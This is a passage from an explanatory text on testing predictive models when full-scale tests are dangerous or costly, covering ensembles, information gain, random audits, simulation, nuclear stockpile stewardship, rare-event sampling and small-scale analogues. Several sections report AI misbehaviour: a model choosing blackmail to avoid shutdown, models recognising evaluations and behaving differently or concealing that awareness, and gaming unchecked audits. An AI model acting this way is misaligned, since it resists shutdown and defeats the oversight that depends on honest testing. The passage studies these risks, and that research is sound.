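If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, fifteen models are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and no number of models is equivalent to more than 2. Comparing the models' scores also cannot reveal an error they all share. If three models score an answer 7, 8 and 9, the differences between the scores are the same whether their average is correct or three points too high. Detecting the shared error requires outside evidence about the answer's quality or an extra assumption.

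### Training models to differ

Researchers can instead train models to differ. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) illustrate this in *Diversify and Disambiguate* with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background would both label every training photograph correctly. A single labelled photograph of a cow in a desert would show which one is right, but ordinary training may never produce both classifiers.

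Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, gives one neural network several outputs, called heads. Every head must fit the labelled training images. The heads must also make nearly independent predictions on a second set of images, which needs no labels and comes from the setting where people will use the model. The method requires independence rather than just disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would still be using the same feature.

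One test of DivDis used pictures of birds. In training, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. Each method's score was its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Two ordinary models scored 34.8%, and DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%. Using some labels to choose the better of the two ordinary models raised their score only to 36.0%, so DivDis's improvement came mainly from having a different candidate to choose.

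Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train models to respond to different parts of the input. A model's input gradient shows how much its output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Their training method penalises pairs of models whose gradients point in similar directions. On its own, this penalty tends to produce models that depend on a few isolated pixels, and the differences between these models rarely matter for real images. A second penalty therefore keeps each gradient close to the data manifold, the small part of all possible pixel patterns that natural images occupy. A separate model learns the manifold from unlabelled images.

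They tried this on collages of four small pictures, any one of which was enough to predict the training label. In each of four tests, only one picture still matched the label, so a model that ignored that picture would score about 50%. The table shows the accuracy of the best model on each test.

| Training | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8 models | 99.8% | 50.0% | about 50% | 50.0% |
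| First penalty only, 1,024 models | 99.5% | 58.1% | 66.8% | 63.0% |
| Both penalties, then fine-tuning, 8 models | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Trained with only that picture matching | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

All eight ordinary models relied on the digit, the easiest picture to learn. Eight models trained with both penalties covered all four pictures about as well as models trained on each picture separately.

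The method also helped detect tumours in tissue images from hospitals absent from the training data. The best of 12 models was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. But Teney and colleagues used the correct answers to identify the best model, and the model that did best at one new hospital was usually not the best at another. Labelling 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, would have been enough to rank the models almost perfectly.

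*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that methods like DivDis depend heavily on the unlabelled images. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the misleading feature matched the true one too often or too rarely in those images. If the two features always match, the images can't be used to tell them apart. Training more than two models brought no meaningful improvement, although the collages needed more than two. If none of the models has learned the right rule, no later test can select it.

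Developers can also vary what a model learns before its final training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues first trained language models on different documents about how the models should behave. Two models could then receive identical alignment training and still end up with different values.

### Choosing the most informative test

When candidates differ, a tester can look for the question whose answer will rule out the most of them. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) proposed training a group of models on the same data, then asking for the true answer to a question on which the models split evenly. In their simplest example, the candidates are numbers between 0 and 1, and each answer shows whether the true number is above or below the one tested.

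Each test at the midpoint of the remaining interval halves it, so ten tests leave an interval 1/1,024 as long as the original. Ten tests at random points leave an interval that is on average a sixth of the original length, and reaching 1/1,024 would take about 2,000 tests. Random tests become less useful because more and more of them fall where the remaining candidates already agree.

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, showed that error falls exponentially even with a group of two, if each question yields at least some minimum amount of information. But Seung and colleagues assumed that answers were noise-free and that one of the candidates was the true rule. Their method also goes through random questions until the group disagrees on one, which takes longer as the candidates become more alike.

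Statisticians had studied the same problem for scientific experiments. In 1965 William Hunter and Albey Reiner suggested running the experiment where two rival models' predictions differ most. A large difference means little if the predictions are very uncertain, so in 1967 George Box and William Hill proposed a criterion that also accounts for this uncertainty and for each model's current probability.

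A rival model may also have adjustable parameters. Suppose one theory of the epidemic described earlier is that patients stay infectious for ten days, and another is that they stay infectious for two. If the transmission rate β is 0.2 under both, the first predicts growth and the second predicts decline. But raising β to 0.6 in the two-day theory makes it predict the same growth as the ten-day theory. To account for such adjustments, Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov proposed in 1975 choosing the experiment with the largest gap between the models' predictions after the rival has been adjusted to fit as well as possible. Early case counts leave almost no gap, but measuring how long patients stay infectious leaves a large one, because changing β doesn't affect that duration.

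### Information per unit of cost

Information theory gives a common scale for comparing tests. The entropy H of a set of probabilities measures uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Before running a test, a tester can calculate how much it should reduce this uncertainty on average:

expected information gain = H(prior) − Σ P(y) × H(posterior after result y)

The sum covers every possible result y. If each candidate definitely predicts yes or no, the expected gain is 1 bit when the probability is split evenly between the two groups, the most any yes-or-no test can give. If the candidates that predict yes have 99% of the probability, the expected gain is only 0.08 bits. Dividing each test's expected gain by its cost gives a way to rank the tests.

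For example, if the three epidemic candidates (with infectious periods D of 2, 10 and 100 days) are equally likely, the uncertainty about which is right is 1.58 bits. In a city of a million with ten people initially infected, infections peak after about 88, 114 or 140 days, depending on the candidate. Observing when they peak would identify the right candidate with certainty.

Officials could instead follow newly infected patients and check after a week whether they are still infectious. The SIR model implies that a share e^(−7/D) of them will be, which is 3%, 50% or 93% depending on D. The table compares tests by how many days officials would have to wait for the results.

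| Test | Days | Expected gain (bits) | Bits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early case counts | 23 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Waiting for the peak | 114 on average | 1.58 | 0.014 |
| One patient | 7 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Twenty patients | 7 | 1.56 | 0.22 |

Studying twenty patients would provide almost as much information as the peak in case counts, and months earlier, when officials can still act on it. Case counts would begin to separate the candidates before the peak, but thousands of people would be infected by then. Recruiting patients would delay the study somewhat, but probably not enough to change the ranking.

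The ranking depends on whether the tester counts total information or information per patient. Following one patient gives 0.48 bits, while following twenty gives only 0.08 bits per patient, because the later patients mostly confirm what the earlier ones showed. But one patient is rarely enough to identify the right candidate. Expected gain also weights all uncertainty equally. If officials only want to know whether halving transmission would stop the growth, they need to distinguish the hundred-day candidate from the other two, and learning whether D is 2 or 10 wouldn't change their decision.

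### Auditing at random

Sometimes people can afford to check any single answer but not all of them. Suppose a model reviews the designs of 10,000 bridges, and an engineer can check each review for $1,000, or $10 million for all of them. The developers could instead check a random 1% for $100,000 and multiply the reward for each checked review by 100. A correct review that would have earned 1 point now has a 1% chance of earning 100, so its expected reward is still 1. In general, if the share checked is q, multiplying the reward by 1/q keeps its expected value the same.

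This scheme makes the reward noisy. Even if every review is correct, the total reward varies by about 10% from one random selection to another. The model must be unable to tell which reviews the engineers will check, or it could be accurate only on those.

Random audits can find mistakes that all the candidates share, which comparing their answers can't reveal. If all the candidates are wrong on the same 1% of questions, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those mistakes.

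But the scheme fails if a single bad answer is catastrophic. If the model approves one bridge that will collapse, there is a 99% chance that nobody checks that review before the bridge opens. Multiplying the penalty by 100 makes up for the missed checks in the average reward, but it doesn't protect the people on the bridge. If the flaw is the only one of its kind, training will probably never penalize it either. To reduce the chance of missing it to 1%, the engineers would have to check 99% of the reviews, which would eliminate almost all the savings.

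### When every useful test costs too much

Ranking tests by the information they give relative to their expense and risk doesn't make any of them acceptable to run. In the drug trial where half the patients died in each arm, giving the drug to someone who had survived without it would yield a full bit of information, but it might kill that patient. A trial of sulphur injections large enough to be informative might weaken the monsoons. The safe, inexpensive tests in these cases have an expected information gain of about zero, so dividing by their low expense and risk doesn't help. Finding where the candidates disagree is still useful, because a system can decline to answer those questions.

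### Tests that lose their power

A test can also stop distinguishing between candidates because developers have trained on it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured this at the AI company Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their evaluation put a model in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

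The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar situations and trained the model on responses that refused the unethical option. This only reduced the rate to 15%. Responses that also explained the ethical reasons for refusing reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. But training on situations like those in the evaluation did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common.

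Bayes' rule shows how much weaker a test becomes as evidence when a model has been trained on similar situations. Suppose one candidate is a model that behaves well everywhere, and the other is a model that misbehaves in situations the test doesn't cover. The first always passes, and the second takes the unethical option in 22% of test situations. The second then has an 8% chance of passing ten in a row, so ten passes favour the first by about 12 to 1. If training on similar situations cuts the second model's rate to 1% without changing its behaviour elsewhere, it has a 90% chance of passing all ten, and the same result favours the first by only 1.1 to 1.

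Training on different material avoided much of this problem. The researchers trained a model to advise users facing ethical dilemmas, whereas in the evaluation the AI itself faces the dilemma. This training lowered the rate on the evaluation as much as the best training on similar situations did, using about 1/28 of the text. The model also did better on the broader audit. Because the training material was unlike the evaluation, the improved score was better evidence of a general change.

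Selecting models by their test scores also weakens the test, even if nobody trains on it. When a developer picks the highest-scoring of K candidate answers, the winner is selected partly for its quality and partly for how much the test overstates that quality. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper limit on the expected overstatement. This limit grows with the square root of log K, so it doubles when the developer searches 10,000 answers instead of 10.

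Using several judges helps only where their errors differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that language models exploited scoring errors less when a group of reward models scored their answers during training. The problem did not disappear, because the reward models shared some errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the scores of several judges at first became more accurate at school mathematics. With longer training, its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell.

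Kutasov and colleagues now look for training methods whose benefits carry over to an evaluation unlike the training data. The evaluation should stay informative for longer than if they trained on it. But each time they keep a method because it scored well, they select for that score, so the evaluation still slowly becomes less informative. Developers therefore also need tests that don't influence how they train or choose the model.

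## Testing in simulation

When a full-scale test is too dangerous, slow or expensive, people often run it on a computer instead. A simulator uses a description of the system and the laws that govern it to calculate what would happen. Nobody gets hurt, and the experimenter can change any detail and run the test again.

But a simulator is a predictor, so it is one more candidate. The three epidemic models described earlier are simulators. Running the hundred-day model a million times would give a peak of 69% every time, however long real patients stayed infectious. That output is equally probable whichever candidate is true, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds between them. Running a simulator shows what its assumptions imply, which can be hard to work out any other way, but evidence for those assumptions has to come from measurements.

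Modellers usually bring in that evidence in four steps. First, they test each component against measurements of that component, such as how long patients stay infectious. Next, they couple the components, which can introduce errors that no component test would show. They then compare the whole simulator with any available full-scale data, preferably data they did not use to adjust it. Finally, they estimate how the remaining error affects the predictions by rerunning the simulator with the full range of inputs that the measurements allow.

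Suppose a study of patients finds that the infectious period D is between 9 and 11 days, and infections are growing at a rate of 0.1 per day. In the SIR model, R0 is then 1 + 0.1D, or between 1.9 and 2.1, so between 14% and 17% of the population is infected at the peak. This range is far narrower than the original 1.5% to 69%, but it accounts only for the errors included in the analysis. If people stay at home once the hospitals fill up, the peak could be well below 14%.

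### Nuclear weapons without nuclear explosions

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, after more than a thousand tests. The Congressional Research Service (2025) traces its replacement, stockpile stewardship, to a policy President Clinton set in 1993. Every year the directors of three national laboratories report whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and whether explosive tests need to resume.

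In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, George Miller (2025), a former director of Lawrence Livermore, describes how it and the other laboratories reach that judgement. Their scientists measure the ageing of high explosives directly and examine the strength and crystal structure of plutonium. They use giant lasers to bring materials to the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion. They also run subcritical experiments, which never reach a self-sustaining chain reaction and so produce no nuclear yield. Neither the American moratorium nor the international test-ban treaty prohibits subcritical experiments.

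The laboratories put the results into computer codes that simulate a whole weapon, then compare the codes' output with records of the old explosions. In the testing era, designers often had to adjust a code differently for different tests of the same family of weapons. A code with enough adjustable numbers can match almost any single explosion, so a match was weak evidence that the physics was right. According to Miller, today's codes can match all the tests of a broad category of warhead at once, often without significant readjustment. No single approach yet matches the entire archive.

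Data from old nuclear tests can still expose mistakes in simulation codes, although the process can be slow. From the 1960s, Livermore's codes implied that some tests had violated the conservation of energy. Physicists needed about five decades, better codes and new experiments to explain the discrepancy.

### Margins and uncertainties

Since 2001 the laboratories have summarised their confidence by comparing margins with uncertainties. A 2009 review by the National Academies explains the method with the example of a detonator that needs 100 volts to fire. In tests of many detonators, this threshold varies by up to 5 volts. Engineers design a firing system that supplies 150 volts, give or take 10.

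margin M = 150 − 100 = 50 volts

uncertainty U = 10 + 5 = 15 volts

M/U = 50/15 ≈ 3.3

A ratio above 1 means that the weakest expected supply still exceeds the highest expected threshold. The laboratories make similar comparisons for each critical stage of the explosion. Some margins are small even under the best of circumstances, including the one for the first stage of the W88, a lightweight warhead with a high yield.

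Detonators are an easy case because engineers can fire hundreds of them. For the nuclear stages, both M and U depend on the codes, which the laboratories have adjusted to match selected test data. If a code leaves out an effect of ageing, the calculated uncertainty leaves it out too. Suppose ageing had raised the detonator's threshold to 145 volts and nobody had noticed. The calculated ratio would still be 3.3, but a firing system that supplied 140 volts would fail to set it off.

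### Critics of stewardship and the position in 2026

The defence analyst Mark Schneider, whom Miller quotes, compares stewardship to putting new aircraft into service without flying them. Schneider also argues that the laboratories have a vested interest in the programme. Miller replies that explosive tests never certified the weapons, because there were too few tests for statistics and hardly any involved a weapon in the form and conditions of military use. Experts always had to make the judgement, with calculations to help them.

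The reply answers the comparison with aircraft, but it also means that the laboratories have little archived data to check their codes against. Miller accepts that the method works only for designs that are close to tested ones and have enough margin. Nobody has exploded a weapon in its present aged state, and the programme is starting to consider designs that differ from tested ones in some details.

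Other doubts have come from the weapons laboratories. In 2019 John Hopkins and David Sharp, two former Los Alamos scientists, argued in *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the basis for assessing the weapons was eroding. A response in the same magazine, *Nuclear Stockpile Reliability*, agreed that explosive tests would increase confidence but asked how much they would harm national security overall. The Cipher Brief's *What's Impacting Assurance in the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile?* reports that in 2014 Los Alamos and Livermore identified a gap in their ability to evaluate how plutonium performs.

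In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Jill Hruby, a former head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is in charge of the weapons, said that very low-yield tests would add information but that stewardship does not need them (Foreign Service Journal, 2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright also saw no need for explosive tests but acknowledged that the president could order them for other reasons (Salem, *Wright*, 2026). In August a State Department official argued that suspected secret Chinese tests justified preparing to resume testing (Salem, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*, 2026).

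On 30 September, the NNSA set off a large underground chemical explosion in Nevada to improve the detection of other countries' nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). When Türkiye Gazetesi covered the experiment in *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, the US government had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

### Steering towards rare events

Even a perfect simulator can be too slow if the outcome being studied is rare. Suppose a safety system has six parts, each with an independent 10% chance of failing on a given day, and an accident happens only if all six fail on the same day. The daily chance of an accident is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, so an ordinary simulation would need about 100 million one-day runs to produce 100 accidents.

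Importance sampling makes accidents more common in the simulation, then weights each one to correct for the change. The modeller raises each part's chance of failure to 50% and runs the simulation. Each accident's weight is its real probability divided by its probability in the altered simulation, which here is (0.1/0.5)⁶ = 0.000064.

| | Ordinary simulation | Altered simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a part fails | 10% | 50% |
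| Chance that all six fail | 1 in a million | 1 in 64 |
| Weight of each accident | 1 | 0.000064 |
| Runs needed for about 100 accidents | 100 million | 6,400 |

The estimate is the total weight divided by the number of runs, or 100 × 0.000064 / 6,400, which is again one in a million. Both simulations have a typical error of about 10%, but the altered one needs only about 1/16,000 as many runs.

The simulated risk is accurate only if the assumptions about the parts are accurate. If all six parts share a power supply that fails one day in 10,000, the true risk is about a hundred times higher than the simulated one. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Weinberg had the same worry about calculated reactor risks.

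Another technique, splitting, suits events that develop over time. Suppose a heatwave develops in three stages, and a simulated summer has a one in ten chance of passing each. Of 1,000 runs, about 100 pass the first stage. The algorithm replaces each of these with ten slightly different copies, each with a tenth of the weight, and does the same after the second stage. About 100 runs end in a heatwave, each with a weight of 1/100. Their total weight is 1, and dividing by the original 1,000 runs gives the right probability, one in 1,000. Without copying, 1,000 runs would have produced about one heatwave.

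### Heatwaves and a redirected hurricane

In splitting, it is hard to tell early which runs are promising, because today's temperature is a poor guide to a heatwave three weeks away. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used forecasts from an AI weather model instead. They started 400 runs of PlaSim, a fairly simple physics-based climate model, on 2 July and looked for extreme heat in the week from 1 August. Every five simulated days, the AI model made 100 quick forecasts from each run. After an initial period that let the runs drift apart, the algorithm tended to copy those with the hottest average forecast and drop those with the coolest.

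PlaSim takes little enough compute that the researchers could also run it 50,000 times without steering and use the result as a reference. The table shows how rare a heatwave each method could handle.

| Method | Runs | Matches the reference for |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting guided by AI forecasts | 400 | Heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years |
| Splitting guided by current temperature | 400 | Up to about once in 100 years |
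| PlaSim without steering | 400 | Up to about once in 50 years |
| The AI model alone | 50,000 | Biased even for events once a decade or so |

For events that happen once in 10,000 years, the method was generally more than 100 times as efficient as ordinary simulation. The exception was the precision of the probabilities for France, where the gain peaked at 25 times and fell to 10 times for the rarest events. Lancelin and colleagues think the fall was probably a sampling error.

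The AI model got the frequency of heatwaves wrong, but it was accurate enough to use for choosing which runs to copy. Bad choices waste runs and make the estimate noisier, but the weights keep the estimate right on average. Modellers can therefore guide the search with a predictor they don't trust, provided that one they do trust generates the events. Here the trusted predictor was PlaSim, and Lancelin and colleagues did not examine how well its rarest heatwaves match real ones.

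Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for an extreme event more directly. They started with the weather two days before Hurricane Fiona reached Canada in 2022 and used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with machine learning, to calculate how small changes to that weather would affect the storm. They then changed the starting weather to bring the storm closer to the one they wanted, and repeated both steps 1,000 times, a procedure called gradient descent. A penalty kept the starting weather close to the observed weather.

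The altered Fiona turned west towards the United States, much as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. Its central pressure fell to 919 hectopascals, compared with 940 for Sandy (lower pressure means a stronger storm). None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size came close to this result. The method gives no probability for such a storm, because it does not sample storms in proportion to how often they occur. Emergency planners can therefore use it to find a worst case to prepare for, but not to decide how much to spend on preparing.

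Even the claim that such a storm is possible depends on the model. NeuralGCM's grid was too coarse to resolve the core of a hurricane, and its unaltered forecast gave Fiona a pressure of 976 hPa, when the real storm's was about 930 to 935. Gradient descent finds changes that lower the pressure in the model, even if they work only because of the model's errors. Hakim and Agrawal reran the altered weather on a finer grid and got 929 hPa, still stronger than Sandy. That makes a grid error less likely, but both versions come from the same family of models and could share other errors.

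### Rare outputs from language models

Developers can run a language model itself, so they don't have to check whether a simulator resembles it. They still have to find failures that may happen once in a million answers, which would be about one a day at a million requests a day.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often random text would lead a small model to choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). The tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured from about 4 billion samples, but each method had only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token, did better than a method that extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs.

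But importance sampling works only if a search can find inputs that produce the behavior in question. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is practically impossible, although the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A search would have the same trouble with a model that misbehaves only after reading a long secret password.

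Later methods keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often random sampling produces a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. They then shifted the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common and reweighted the results to correct for the shift. This matched the full estimates but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

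Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. They tested events as rare as one in a billion on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the tests that were easiest to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, even after accounting for training the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, which is rough but close enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million.

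The main danger is that the copy learns one way of producing the event and misses the others. Most estimates will then be too low, with an occasional huge one when a missed case turns up. Even good estimates apply only to the prompts that developers try. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could alter the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. They also used another language model to classify answers as harmful, so any harm that this model consistently failed to detect would be missing from every estimate.

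### Mistakes that the simulator shares

A simulator can't reveal an error that it shares with the candidate being tested. For instance, an AI climate model trained on a physics-based simulator can reproduce that simulator's mistakes. A similar problem arises when engineers use the same simulation code to design a warhead and to check it. If they choose the design with the largest calculated margin, they will tend to choose one whose margin the code overstates. A second laboratory's code may reveal the error, unless both laboratories took the same wrong assumption from the same old tests.

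Full-scale data can test a model only on the kinds of events they cover. A century of weather records can show whether a climate model produces the right number of twenty-year heatwaves. Two models could pass that test while their estimates of the probability of a once-in-10,000-years heatwave still differ tenfold. Rare-event sampling would reveal the difference with little computation, but it wouldn't show which model is right.

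### Models that recognise a test

Unlike plutonium, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. If it behaves well only when it suspects a test, it would pass every test it recognises. Developers might still catch such a model once it is in use, often by having another AI model review its actions and reasoning. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

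Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of whether six models respected warnings while they worked. The researchers compared a simulated test with similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In 57% to 84% of the simulated cases and 5% to 24% of the real ones, the models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test. All six did worse in the simulated test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

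The models' success rate depended on what they guessed the test was for. It was 61% when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 23% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because the warnings then looked like part of an attack. The researchers could match simulated and real cases only approximately, so some of the gap may come from differences between the tasks.

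Counting how often models mention a test may also miss many cases where they recognize one. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

Developers can make tests more convincing by building them from real conversations. OpenAI warns that a model may still notice that it is being tested if the simulated tools return inconsistent results, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next.

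## Testing on small-scale analogues

Researchers can test a smaller, weaker or earlier real system in place of a dangerous or expensive one. This analogue might be a model ship, a laboratory animal or a language model trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Tests on it produce real observations, so they can rule out candidates, which a simulation alone can't do because its results are only calculations. But candidates that make the same predictions about a model ship may still make different predictions about the full-size ship.

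### What a model ship can show

For some physical systems, engineers know exactly when a small system can be used to predict a large one. The laws of physics don't depend on the choice of units, so they can be written in terms of dimensionless numbers, which are combinations of quantities whose units cancel. If two systems have the same shape and the same value of every relevant dimensionless number, they behave alike apart from scale. In the SIR model, for example, the peak depends only on R0 = βD. A disease with β = 0.02 and D = 100 days has the same R0 as the ten-day infection described earlier, so its epidemic would run ten times as slowly but reach the same peak of 15%.

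Two dimensionless numbers matter most for the drag on a ship:

Froude number = V / √(gL)

Reynolds number = VL / ν

V is the ship's speed, L its length, g the strength of gravity and ν the viscosity of the water. The Froude number governs the waves the ship makes, and the Reynolds number governs the friction along its hull. The table compares a ship with its 1:25 scale model in the same water.

| | Ship | Model, same Froude number | Model, same Reynolds number |
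|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 125 m | 5 m | 5 m |
| Speed | 10 m/s | 2 m/s | 250 m/s |
| Froude number | 0.29 | 0.29 | 36 |
| Reynolds number | 1.25 billion | 10 million | 1.25 billion |

A model ship can't match the full-size ship's Froude number and Reynolds number at the same speed. Matching the Reynolds number would require towing the model at 250 metres per second, which nobody can do, so engineers match the Froude number. The model then moves at a fifth of the ship's speed, and its Reynolds number is 125 times smaller, so the tank reproduces the waves accurately but not the friction.

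The naval architect William Froude dealt with this in the 1870s by separating friction from wave drag. Suppose the model has 5 square metres of hull under water and the measured drag is 42 newtons. A standard formula gives 30 newtons of friction, which leaves 12 for the waves. At equal Froude numbers, wave drag grows with the cube of the length, so a ship 25 times as long as the model has 15,625 times the wave drag, or about 190 kilonewtons. Friction grows more slowly. The formula gives about 230 kilonewtons at the ship's Reynolds number, compared with 470 if friction also grew with the cube of the length. The ship's total drag is therefore about 420 kilonewtons, instead of the 660 predicted by scaling up both parts in the same way.

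The tank tests check the wave drag but not the friction formula at full scale. A rival formula that matched the friction formula at a Reynolds number of 10 million but differed at a billion would pass every test in the tank. Engineers need other evidence for friction at full scale, such as measurements on real ships. They also can't use dimensional analysis to check whether they have listed every quantity that matters.

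### A reaction and a cell type that nobody counted

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was about 15. The lithium in the fuel was roughly 40% lithium-6 and 60% lithium-7. A neutron that hits lithium-6 produces tritium, which fuses with deuterium and releases energy. The designers treated lithium-7 as practically inert, but a neutron with more than about 2.8 million electronvolts of energy can break it up, producing tritium and leaving a neutron free to react again. Fusion of deuterium and tritium releases neutrons of about 14 million electronvolts, far above that threshold. Fallout reached inhabited atolls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

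Experiments with slow neutrons would have been consistent with the designers' assumption that lithium-7 is inert. But no number of them could have changed the odds between that assumption and the hypothesis that lithium-7 is inert only to neutrons below 2.8 million electronvolts, because both predict the same results for slow neutrons. Firing fast neutrons at a small sample of lithium-7 would have distinguished the two.

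Monkeys were the analogue for humans in safety tests of TGN1412, an antibody that activated immune cells called T cells by binding to CD28, a receptor on their surface. The monkeys tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight without serious harm. In a London drug trial in March 2006, six healthy volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a five-hundredth of that dose. All six had a violent immune reaction within hours, and several of their organs failed. They survived after intensive care.

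Milligrams per kilogram was a poor basis for comparing doses. The share of receptors that the drug occupies is a dimensionless number closer to the mechanism, and a British expert group later estimated it at about 90% in the volunteers. But matching that share in the monkeys would not have revealed the danger, since their far larger dose must have occupied most of their receptors too and did them little harm. In 2010 Eastwood and colleagues traced the difference to one type of T cell, which carries CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys the developers had used, so the reaction that injured the volunteers could not have occurred in the monkeys at any dose.

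### Hiding the most extreme known cases

Researchers can test extrapolation on a small scale by training a predictor on the milder cases on record and checking whether it predicts the most extreme ones, which they held out. They already know what happened in those cases, so they can see when a predictor extrapolates badly.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran such a test on FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They removed from the 1979–2015 training data every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly means every sample with a cyclone of Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data. As a control, they trained another version on data that kept the strong cyclones but lost a random quarter of the samples. They trained five copies of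 each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

The versions were about equally accurate on global weather and on weak cyclones, but they disagreed about the strongest storms. The versions trained with strong cyclones forecast the intensification fairly well. The version trained without them forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals, while the pressures in the real storms fell below 970. If a forecast began when a storm was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken, with no sign that anything was wrong.

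The training data still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help the model predict strong tropical cyclones. Such storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. Strong cyclones in another ocean did help. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones only from the Western Pacific, or only from the North Atlantic, the model predicted much stronger storms in that ocean than when they removed strong cyclones everywhere.

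The same distinction explains an apparent success at extrapolation. In April 2024, an average of 60 millimetres of rain fell across the area around Dubai in 12 hours. The most in the AI models' training data for that area was 33 millimetres, but GraphCast, another AI model, predicted over 50 five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) then trained GraphCast further on data in which similar storms elsewhere never exceeded 30 millimetres. Its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30, although it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly. GraphCast had apparently learned about heavy rain from similar storms elsewhere, not by extrapolating from Dubai's lighter ones.

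A test in October 2026 had better results. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, trained a model called StormGen on rainfall in southeast Texas after removing the 96 most extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave it the first hours of each hidden storm and had it generate 32 possible continuations. For a typical storm, 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its true duration and its peak intensity, and this share was not systematically lower for the worst storms. StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet because it was instructed to generate an extreme storm, so the test showed that it could produce a plausible one but not that it could predict when one was coming.

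The rehearsal is only an analogue, so a model that can extrapolate from Category 2 storms to Category 5 could still fail to extrapolate from the worst storm on record to a worse one. A failure is more informative than a success, and because FourCastNet failed, anyone who relies on a similar model for unprecedented cyclones needs a reason to expect it to do better.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

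Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested extrapolation on a larger scale, without retraining any models, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026). They collected cases from 2018 and 2020 in which temperature or wind speed broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month, including 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone. Most of the AI models beat HRES, Europe's leading physics-based forecast, on ordinary temperatures and winds, but HRES was more accurate on the records at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were capped.

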